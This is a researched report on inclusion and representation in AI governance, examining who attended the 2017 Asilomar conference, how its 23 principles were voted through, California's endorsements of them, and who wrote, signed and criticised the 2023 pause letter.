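# Who sets the agenda for AI safety and AI ethics: inclusion, representation and public participation

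## The 2017 meeting, the 2023 letter and the charge against them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that makes grants, holds conferences and lobbies governments over the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2017 it gathered researchers, executives and philosophers at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and the meeting produced a list of 23 principles for AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Critics say that both times a small, closed and wealthy circle spoke in the name of humanity and so decided what everyone else would argue about. The complaint is relevant well beyond FLI, because companies, governments and the United Nations have since had to decide whom to invite when they discuss AI.

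### The institute, the conference and the letter

A group of academics and entrepreneurs founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. They included the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Volunteers ran it at first, according to FLI's *About us*. FLI's *Finances* reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities. Elon Musk gave the seed money for FLI's first AI safety grants, and in 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a very large gift, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI now refuses money from AI companies.

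The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, immediately after a workshop for FLI grant holders. The timetable in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), published for FLI, gives a fair idea of what the organisers thought worth discussing. Friday afternoon covered economics and how automation could raise prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose. Saturday covered human-level AI (whether it will come, when, and what stands in the way) and then superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. Law, policy and ethics shared Sunday morning.

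The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sets out five voluntary principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Signatories agree, for instance, that teams building AI should cooperate and not cut corners on safety, that the wealth AI creates should benefit all of humanity, that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should match their expected impact. The institute counts 5,720 signatures.

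The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was more specific. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. More than 31,000 people signed it. Its line "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" could have come from the institute's critics.

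### Safety, ethics and longtermism

People who study what can go wrong with AI fall largely into two communities. AI safety is concerned mainly with accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI, including catastrophic risks. AI ethics is concerned mainly with discrimination, labour, surveillance and concentrated power in AI systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the authorship of 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one community or the other.

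FLI belongs to the safety side, while its critics mostly share the concerns of the ethics side, so their dispute about who was included is partly about which harms should come first. The two questions are easy to confuse, but someone can object to the process while thinking the safety worries are well founded, or find the process ordinary and the worries overblown.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, nine months after the conference, which he attended. Longtermists have reason to worry that AI could cause extinction, because that would prevent all later generations from existing. But someone who cares only about people alive now will have much the same priorities if they think the danger is high this century. Fear of extinction alone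 is therefore poor evidence that someone is a longtermist.

### Agenda setting and representation

Agenda setting means choosing which questions people discuss and which options they consider, rather than deciding the answers. In Undark's *We Let Tech Companies Frame the Debate Over AI Ethics*, the journalist Robert David Hart gives an example from public health. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization, launched the campaign to eradicate polio, but groups from the United States and similarly rich countries led it. Poorer countries also wanted to be rid of polio, but Hart says that they would rather have spent the money on more pressing local problems and that international pressure distorted their health priorities. The choice of polio as the subject shaped those priorities without any need to argue over whether polio is bad. Poorer countries had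 seats in the Assembly, but those seats did not give them control over its agenda.

The dispute also involves two senses of "representation" from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. A body represents people descriptively when its members resemble them in traits such as sex, region or income. It represents them substantively when it advances their interests, whoever its members are. A body can do either without the other. For example, a conference with as many women as men might ignore hiring software that marks women down, while an all-male committee of engineers might get the software withdrawn.

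Pitkin also described formal representation, which depends on how representatives get their position and whether the people they act for can punish them. FLI does not represent humanity in this sense, because nobody elected it to speak for humanity and nobody can vote it out. The same is true of nearly every campaigning group and of FLI's critics, so the complaint needs a further basis.

### The charge

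Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, and Andrew Maynard made the earliest version of the complaint in a Guardian article in February 2017, within weeks of the conference. Maynard had attended and appears in FLI's group photograph.

In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Stilgoe (2023) grants that the 2017 meeting was more inclusive than its model, the 1975 conference of geneticists at the same place, but calls the result "a set of weak and speculative principles". He credits the scientists with raising the alarm, but objects that an alarm does not tell anyone what to do next and that governments need to hear from the people whose lives and livelihoods AI will disrupt. A year later, in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) criticized Eric Schmidt, the former head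 of Google and a speaker at Asilomar, for telling an interviewer that nobody outside the industry could understand what is possible. The political theorist Hélène Landemore raises the complaint again in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, starting from a newer statement, *We Must Act Now*, which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. She objects that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future without including the public in that "we".

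Two Canadian scholars, Blue and Hogan (2024), make the charge most fully in *Getting democracy wrong*. They treat the 2017 principles and the 2023 letter as a single process copied from the geneticists: an invitation-only meeting, rules written by experts, and a call for a moratorium. In their view, this "Asilomar model" lets the people who build a technology define what is wrong with it, while the public and regulators wait for their conclusions. They argue that FLI's version promoted longtermist beliefs, restricted public engagement, and strengthened industry's hold on AI governance.

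On longtermism, they argue that talk of superintelligence and extinction drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as entrenched racism and sexism, surveillance, poor working conditions and the growing power of a few companies. The text of the principles gives this argument mixed support. They rely heavily on a phrase in the short preamble, which promises benefits "in the decades and centuries ahead", but that is weak evidence of a whole philosophy. They also say the principles assume that AI will become superintelligent, whereas the nineteenth begins "There being no consensus" and warns only against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI's capabilities. Thirteen of the 23 principles concern ethics and values, including privacy and shared prosperity, but the words "discrimination" and "bias" appear nowhere in the list, a striking omission for 2017.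 The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* denies that FLI has any affiliation with longtermism or with effective altruism, the related movement for doing the most good with one's money and time. That is an interested party's statement about the organisation today, so it cannot settle what the organisers had in mind in 2017.

On public engagement, the criticism is that people who were not invited had no chance to shape the programme or the discussion, although FLI put the talks online afterwards. Blue and Hogan add that leading scholars of AI ethics were absent, and that FLI claims to speak about benefits for all humanity from the position of an "economically privileged, predominantly white constituency". They offer no count of the participants by income or race. They also make two factual errors. They put attendance at over 1,000, but FLI's page names about 160 people,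 and they list the AI ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker among the absent, though she is in the photograph. The attendance error weakens their own case, since a meeting of 160 is much more exclusive than one of 1,000.

As for industry, they contrast the publicly funded scientists who led the 1975 meeting with the organisers of 2017, whom they describe as a network of rich individuals and well-funded technology organisations, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". The claim that all of them had such interests goes too far. Conn lists three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee with posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM and four with only university posts, though professors can also own shares. The sponsors included Musk and Tallinn, but also an academic research centre.

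The pause letter fits poorly with this part of Blue and Hogan's argument. They observe that a pause runs against the technology industry's profit motive, which is why they thought it would never happen. It is hard to see how a demand that companies give up profits also serves to entrench their control. Blue and Hogan's best reply is that the letter gives ordinary people no part in the pause except through their governments. Laboratories and independent experts would write the safety rules, developers would work with policymakers, and society would get "a chance to adapt". Within days of the letter's publication, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that its language about powerful digital minds shifted responsibility away from the companies.

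### Six claims to test

The charge that "they spoke for humanity and had no right to" combines at least six claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The group was narrow | Attendance lists and signatures, sorted by sex, region, employer and field |
| It was rich and had a financial interest | Funding records, employers, investments |
| The process was closed | Rules of invitation, and records of who could propose, change or reject a principle |
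| Its composition shaped the agenda | Comparison with other groups that faced a similar task, and surveys of what the wider public would put first |
| That agenda shaped public debate | Adoption by legislatures, press coverage, research funding, and experiments on whether attention to one risk crowds out another |
| Wider participation would do better | Trials of citizens' assemblies and public input schemes, together with an argument about what "better" means |

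Records can largely settle who attended and who paid. The Future of Life Institute's own profile page, *Asilomar AI Principles*, describes its conferences as "invite-only", so that part of the charge of closure is not in dispute. How much say the guests had remains an open question.

The hardest part of the charge to show is that the group's makeup shaped its agenda, and critics tend to assume it. A narrow group might pick the same topics as a broad one. A group representative of the world's population might also have spent its Saturday on superintelligence if the same hosts had chosen its members for their interest in the subject. Nobody can rerun the January 2017 meeting with different guests, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, and it will probably stay weaker than the evidence about who attended.

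There is at least some sign that the agenda spread. California's legislature endorsed the principles without a dissenting vote in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), and Blue and Hogan credit the principles with setting the agenda for later frameworks. But a legislature can endorse principles without changing what it does, and Stilgoe thinks principles of this sort have done little to make the technology more ethical. These assessments can both be true if the principles influenced what officials and journalists talk about but had little effect on what engineers build. In that case, press coverage and policy debates are better places to look for their influence than the products.

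The critics are most divided over whether wider participation would do better. Stilgoe and Landemore want citizens' assemblies. Blue and Hogan are warier. They warn that engagement can become "a procedural end-in-itself" and a substitute for political struggle, and they ask for more than consultation, including stronger powers to halt harmful uses and a transfer of AI profits to the public. "Better" could mean that the people affected had a fair say, that the advice was wiser, or that a government or company went on to decide differently. Citizens could get a fair hearing and still change nothing, but someone who thinks people are owed a fair hearing in any case would not count that as failure.

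## Who attended Asilomar and how the principles were agreed

The fullest record of who went to Asilomar is the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees*, a booklet of 149 short biographies compiled for the meeting. A biography does not prove that the person attended, but the caption to the group photograph, which Conn published four days after the conference closed, supports nearly all of them. It lists 132 of the 149 as in the picture and another 15 as "Not in photo". The other two, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, had speaking slots on the programme. The caption also names nine people who have no biography, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, which brings the total to 158. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), published by IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director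 was among the guests, gives a round figure of 150.

### The guests by employer and country

The table below is this report's own count from the biographies, not a figure FLI has published. It sorts people by their main post and where that post was.

| Main post in January 2017 | US | UK | Elsewhere | Place not given | Total | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 42 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 68 | 10 |
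| Company, investment firm or own venture | 27 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 43 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Other non-profit or foundation | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 7 |
| Government or United Nations body | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Human rights or civil liberties group | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **99** | **30** | **14** | **6** | **149** | **28** |

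Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Yann LeCun worked for both Facebook and New York University and appears here under Facebook. OpenAI has its own row because it was still a non-profit at the time. The count of women is based on names and pronouns. Moving a few people between rows would not much change the overall result that 87% of the guests worked in the United States or Britain and 81% were men.

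The "elsewhere" column consists of eight people in continental Europe and Iceland, two in Canada, two in Australia, one in Japan, and Andrew Ng, who worked for the Chinese company Baidu. Nobody had a stated main post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The count is based on where people worked, not where they came from. Claudia Passos-Ferreira, a philosopher who had trained and worked in Rio de Janeiro, counts under the United States because she was visiting two universities in New York.

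The psychiatrist Scott Siskind, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, attended the conference and described it there a month later in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He wrote that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, some of them well connected in their own governments, and that they realised they had no such contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He worried that two countries racing to build a powerful system might both skip the safety tests, and that a group without Chinese or Russian contacts could do little to stop them. He ended by asking any Chinese or Russian AI scientists among his readers to get in touch.

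The guests were concentrated among fewer employers than the table suggests. Eighteen of them, about one in eight, worked for Google, its parent company Alphabet or DeepMind, which Google owned. Of the 22 people from other non-profits, 12 came from just three organisations: FLI itself, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on the risks of superintelligence), and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that also helped to sponsor the conference. Another seven, counted under universities, belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. So many of the guests counted as academic or non-profit were part of the AI safety community. This is unsurprising, since FLI had called the conference to discuss its own subject, but it means that the number of employers overstates the range of opinion.

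Several of the guests were wealthy technology executives or investors. They included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Alphabet's chairman Eric Schmidt, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, who was also a partner in a venture capital firm. FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an active investor, and Alexander Tamas ran a technology investment company. Musk, Tallinn and Tamas were also three of the five sponsors. The one academic sponsor was the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, whose director, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, had been involved in starting or investing in several companies, including DeepMind. His business ties support Blue and Hogan's argument about vested interests, though a professor's stake in a start-up is far smaller than Schmidt's in Google. Six graduate students also attended.

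Four attendees fit the critics' description poorly. Anthony Romero ran the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which brings lawsuits over racial profiling and imprisonment. Stephen Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch and had helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research studied data discrimination and algorithmic accountability, and six months earlier had co-chaired a White House symposium on AI's social and economic effects. Andrew Maynard, as the first section described, returned home and co-wrote the earliest criticism of the meeting.

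Both rights groups spoke on Sunday, the last morning, in the session on law, policy and ethics. The programme that Conn published names eight women as speakers, five of them in that session. The main panel on superintelligence, the afternoon before, had nine members, all men. The participation of Romero and Goose could be cited as evidence that the conference was inclusive, and the timetable as evidence that it treated their concerns as secondary. Some session had to be on Sunday morning, so the slot itself was not a slight. Still, if FLI had mixed the subjects, neither chance nor tidy scheduling would be likely to produce so sharp a split.

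Nobody listed in the booklet was a trade union official or an elected politician, which seems odd for a meeting that spent a whole afternoon on automation and incomes. Four men discussed the effects on the economy and society that afternoon: Schmidt, Hoffman and the economists Andrew McAfee and Jeffrey Sachs. According to Slate Star Codex, many at the conference were very optimistic about teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to write software. Siskind wanted to ask how that would work when, by his figures, 30–50% of children fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he had looked up the statistic. A truck driver might have raised the problem sooner, and this is about as close as the record comes to showing that the makeup of the group affected what it discussed. It is also only one guest's anecdote, told partly as a joke.

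### The critics' account against the record

Blue and Hogan may have taken their attendance figure of over 1,000 from the signatures, since FLI's page for the principles once put the number of AI and robotics researchers who had signed at 1,200. Meredith Whittaker, whom they list as absent, is in the booklet as head of Google's Open Research Group, and the caption places her in the front row. She is not on the programme, so the record shows that she attended but not whether anybody listened to her.

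Blue and Hogan name five other scholars of AI ethics as missing: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble. They are right, as none of the five is in the booklet or the caption. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as missing, but Gebru founded it in 2021, so nobody could have invited it in 2017. Their claim that human-rights organisations were absent overlooks the ACLU and Human Rights Watch.

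Their description of the sessions also needs correcting. They say that much of the conference centred on the permissibility of innovation, ways to get round regulation, and the inevitability of superintelligence. But the session on law was about how to update legal systems and treaties to make them "more fair, ethical and efficient", which does not suggest an attempt to avoid regulation. The session on superintelligence was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and the one before it was about whether human-level AI would happen at all. Only one of the five main sessions was about superintelligence, or two if the session on human-level AI counts.

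Siskind liked the conference and shared its worries, but his account supports the critics more strongly than this. He thought the mixed programme was a way to make AI safety respectable. In his telling, researchers could say they were going to hear about autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Once there, they saw prestigious people applauded for "breaking the taboo" on the subject. This, he wrote, led people to believe that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was joking, though not entirely. If he was right, the broad guest list helped put superintelligence on the agenda of people who had been avoiding it, which he counted as a success.

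Attendance is also a poor guide to endorsement. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 announcement about California names Romero as a signatory of the principles. It also names the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, who both attended, and Stephen Hawking, who is not in the booklet. It does not mention Goose, Crawford, Whittaker or Maynard, but it gives only 11 names from more than 3,800, so their absence means little.

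Maynard's views are easier to establish because FLI interviewed him for its podcast ten months later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), he called himself something of a cynic about projections of superintelligence. He saw no sense in spending millions on a hypothetical threat while neglecting nearer problems such as algorithmic bias. Stilgoe added that scientists who gather to assess a risk usually frame it in ways that lead to technical solutions, and that in discussions of superintelligence the answer is normally more AI, delivered by engineers. FLI deserves some credit for broadcasting these criticisms. The interview also shows that a person's presence in the photograph is little evidence of what they thought.

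Neither the booklet nor the caption records race or income, so Blue and Hogan's description of an economically privileged and mostly white constituency is plausible but not confirmed by a count. The programme shows who spoke on stage, but nobody published a record of the discussions at the tables. The organisers discouraged guests from reporting who had said what, so that people could speak freely. This is a common and sensible rule at private meetings, but it means outsiders cannot check who argued for or against an item.

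### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that the conference was meant to find out the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". That is a modest claim to speak for a profession, and the guest list supports it far better than it would support a claim to speak for humanity. The principles go further, since they set out what should happen to all of humanity's prosperity. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute hoped to involve a very diverse set of stakeholders while grounding the process in the knowledge of the developers "who really understand what systems are being developed".

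FLI's staff began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the guests for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.

At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list and gave detailed comments. Siskind remembers this as a lunch session in which each table could change the wording and decide which principles it supported. A Harvard professor calmly steered Siskind's table to what seemed, in hindsight, the right answers. Siskind's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", and some people rolled their eyes at the whole project. The groups produced several new principles, better versions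 of old ones and, in some cases, competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

The guests had a real say because they could add principles as well as approve them, and they added some both before and during the meeting. FLI had most of its influence at the start, when it chose the reports, wrote the first list and chose the guests. Its account leaves out that first list, the principles that failed, the votes for each principle and the number of people who answered the final survey. Without the first list, readers cannot tell how much the guests changed it.

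After the conference, FLI opened a moderated web page, the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment on each principle if they behaved as they would in a professional seminar. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who was not at the conference, had objected by 1 February. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the list calls for transparency only where AI causes harm or helps to decide court cases. He thought this much too narrow for a technology that, according to the same list, is expected to change life on Earth, and wanted the public to know what advanced systems were for and how they worked. The two principles he criticised, the seventh and eighth, still have the same narrow scope. A month earlier, a conference guest with the same objection could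 have proposed an alternative version and had it put to a vote.

### What a 90% rule does

With a 90% threshold, slightly more than a tenth of the voters could block a principle. If all 149 people in the booklet voted, that meant 15 people. The 18 employees of Google, Alphabet and DeepMind could have blocked one on their own, although nothing suggests that they voted together. The two people from rights groups would have needed 13 others to vote with them.

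This veto lets a small minority keep something out of the document, but to put something in, the minority must win over nearly everyone else. Anyone who wanted a principle against discriminatory software would have needed 135 votes, and 15 people who found it vague, political or off the subject could have stopped it. It is not known whether anyone proposed one. Biased algorithms were among the topics of the conference, and Siskind recalls much concern about opaque systems, giving the example of a prisoner refused parole for reasons that no one can discover. The final list addresses that concern with a principle that courts should get an explanation they can check. Such an explanation would help the prisoner find out about bias, but the principle does not require the system to be free of it.

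The rule also constrained FLI itself. Under a simple majority, the organisers and their allies could have passed much stronger language about superintelligence over the objections of sceptics, and Siskind says that many of the researchers present were publicly sceptical. A high bar makes sense for a host that wants doubters to sign the document too, but it means that contested proposals are either dropped or reworded to remove whatever was contested.

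Autonomous weapons seem to be an example. In 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for an international ban on them, which some 20,000 people supported, according to IIIM. The eighteenth Asilomar principle is only that "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," which is compatible with building such weapons as long as there is no race to do so. FLI has not published the competing versions, so there is no proof that a ban was proposed and rejected. But the final wording is much weaker than the ban FLI had called for two years earlier, even though the co-founder of the campaign for a ban attended.

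Siskind called most of the principles "generic platitudes". Aguirre saw the vagueness as a strength at that early stage. The first principle says research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", and he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." Two computer scientists who had signed the list differed over the nineteenth principle, which is about avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it to mean that people should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for the worst. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything, but said the principle "bothers me" because to him it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from problems that were likely to be bigger and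 nearer, and said he was much more worried about lost jobs and the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income, or about terrorists using AI to kill people.

Weld's reservation is brief but important because it shows a limit of the vote. The survey asked people whether they supported a principle, but it could not record whether someone thought the principle was true and its prominence misleading. Weld's and Yampolskiy's signatures therefore count the same, even though the two held nearly opposite views on what deserves attention. To its credit, FLI published both comments on the same page, but the 90% figure has been repeated much more widely than the comments.

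Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed with a longer list of doubts. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he valued the document as a "meta-analysis" of earlier lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. But he pointed out that the principles on beneficial intelligence and shared benefit implicitly rest on consequentialism, the view that what matters morally is the total of good and bad outcomes. He said engineers find it natural to add up benefits, whereas someone who starts from rights would object to harming a small group to benefit a larger one. He also worried about the twenty-first principle, which says that efforts against catastrophic risks should match their expected impact. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability yields an enormous expected loss, so the calculation can mislead.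 Lin attended Asilomar and could vote in the survey, but his objections led to no change in the wording. He signed anyway because the document seemed to be heading in the right direction.

Lin told Gizmodo that people at the conference talked a great deal about making AI fit human values but hardly discussed which values those were. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question. A wider group would at least have made it harder to avoid, though they would not necessarily have answered it and might well have found 90% agreement harder to reach. None of the 23 principles gives the general public a part in deciding what AI should be used for. The third calls for healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers. The seventeenth says that those who control advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which society depends. The last appeals to "widely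 shared ethical ideals" without saying how anyone would find out what these are.

### California takes up the principles

The principles gathered signatures quickly. Nearly 2,300 people had signed by the time of Gizmodo's report in February 2017, including 880 robotics and AI researchers. Anyone could sign through FLI's website. The 2023 pause letter quoted the principles near its beginning and called them widely endorsed, so FLI was drawing on their authority to support the letter.

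The Asilomar principles had their clearest success with lawmakers in California, where Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting them, ACR 215, in 2018. When Techwire asked him about it, he said that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. Critics complain that Asilomar's members were too eminent and too close to the industry, but Kiley saw this as a reason to support the principles.

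More than 60 members of the Assembly joined as co-authors. The Senate passed the resolution by 39 votes to none on 30 August, with one senator not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The unanimous vote required little of legislators, however. CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists four hearings and floor sessions between June and August, which took 62 minutes in total, including 5 on the Senate floor. The resolution expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for related public policy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

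The Assembly tried again in 2023 with a nearly identical text, ACR 96. As reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the resolution divides the principles' 5,720 signatories into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". The second group is everyone else who filled in the form to sign, and FLI's own page calls them "others".

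The California State Assembly's committee analysis of ACR 96 went further and said the principles are intended to put people's wellbeing before corporate profits. None of the 23 principles mentions profits, and with 43 guests from companies and investment firms, it seems unlikely that a principle like that would have won the 90% vote it needed. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. Nine days later it went to the Senate's judiciary committee, and CalMatters (2023) shows no further action.

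## Who wrote and signed the pause letter and later statements

Most of the people who signed the pause letter had no chance to propose changes to it, whereas the guests at Asilomar six years earlier could propose changes to a principle before they voted on it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, so FLI had good technical advice. The FAQ does not name the non-profits, so it is unclear whether any of FLI's advisers worked on discrimination or labour.

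Elon Musk, who signed, received more attention than either of them. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, correcting an earlier version that called it the primary donor. Some people suspected that Musk wanted to hold back OpenAI, and he set up a competitor, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Reuters offers no evidence that Musk influenced FLI in other ways, although a donor could.

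### Counting the signatures

Counts of the letter's signatures vary by source and date. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 when the letter came out, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the total at over 50,000 within two months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives 31,810 in *FLI Open Letters*. The larger figure may have included signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

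In its FAQ, FLI says over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors signed the pause letter. Together they outnumber all the signatures Reuters counted on the day FLI first published the FAQ. FLI says it keeps updating the page, so it may have added the figures later, or it may have counted names not yet on the public list. It does not say how large the executives' companies were. Early signatories included the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

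Some of the first signatures were false. FLI had meant to keep the letter private, but someone shared it on social media before its release, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had not signed. FLI then tightened its checks and said that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. That assurance does not cover the thousands further down.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) described the signatories as "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". California's Assembly had similarly called the ordinary signatories of the Asilomar principles "leaders". Anyone could sign either document, so the totals are better evidence of public interest than of expert opinion.

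### The critics' statement and FLI's answers

FLI cited 12 pieces of research in the letter to support its claims. Four of the experts behind that research, who had neither written nor signed the letter, objected within days. Three of them, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The three published a reply with their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major.

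Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks and other systems that help people tell real media from synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI.

But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful proposals. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing and towards the hypothetical risks that preoccupy longtermists. They accused FLI of addressing none of that harm, which included the exploitation of workers and theft of data to make products that profit a handful of firms, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They also pointed out that a footnote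 in the letter gave eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic", although eugenics has done real damage since the nineteenth century.

They also objected to the language about minds. They argued that people who believe a chatbot is sentient will trust it too readily and will blame it for harm that its builders should answer for. They did not accept that society must "adapt" to AI, because they saw the race to build larger models as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for their products' output.

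They were as wary of letting professors decide as of letting executives decide, because they thought most academics enjoying the AI boom depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say. Their examples were immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers.

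FLI did address at least one present harm, contrary to the critics' claim. The letter warned that machines could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", and the watermarks that the critics praised are a remedy for that. But the critics are right that FLI, while worried about the jobs AI might eliminate, left out the badly paid workers who were already helping to create it.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter set out priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose research FLI had also cited, had argued that present-day AI could already affect how people make decisions about climate change and nuclear war, so AI could add to existential risks without reaching human-level intelligence.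 Her objection does not fit the usual division between AI safety and AI ethics, because she shared FLI's concern about catastrophe but thought FLI had misidentified the cause.

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He added that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another researcher FLI had cited, stood by the letter.

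FLI published its FAQ on the same day as the critics' statement, so the FAQ responds to general criticism rather than to theirs. In answer to Mitchell's question, FLI proposed measuring how powerful a model is by the amount of computing used to train it. On hype, it said it was assuming that AI could soon match the best humans at almost any task, and conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It denied being unconcerned about present harms, listing discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour and the environment, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and the US government's risk management framework.

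This is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, and experiments can test whether warnings about extinction distract people from other harms. This answer is weaker against the charge of exclusion. FLI wrote that all concerned stakeholders should be able to contribute, but the same page shows that a few had helped with the letter and the rest could only sign it.

### Why some early signatories signed

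Struckman and Kupiec, then MIT students, wanted to know whether the signatories of the pause letter agreed with it. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, because a message from an MIT address was sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two online forms. The contributors lived on five continents and included retired academics, law professors and company heads.

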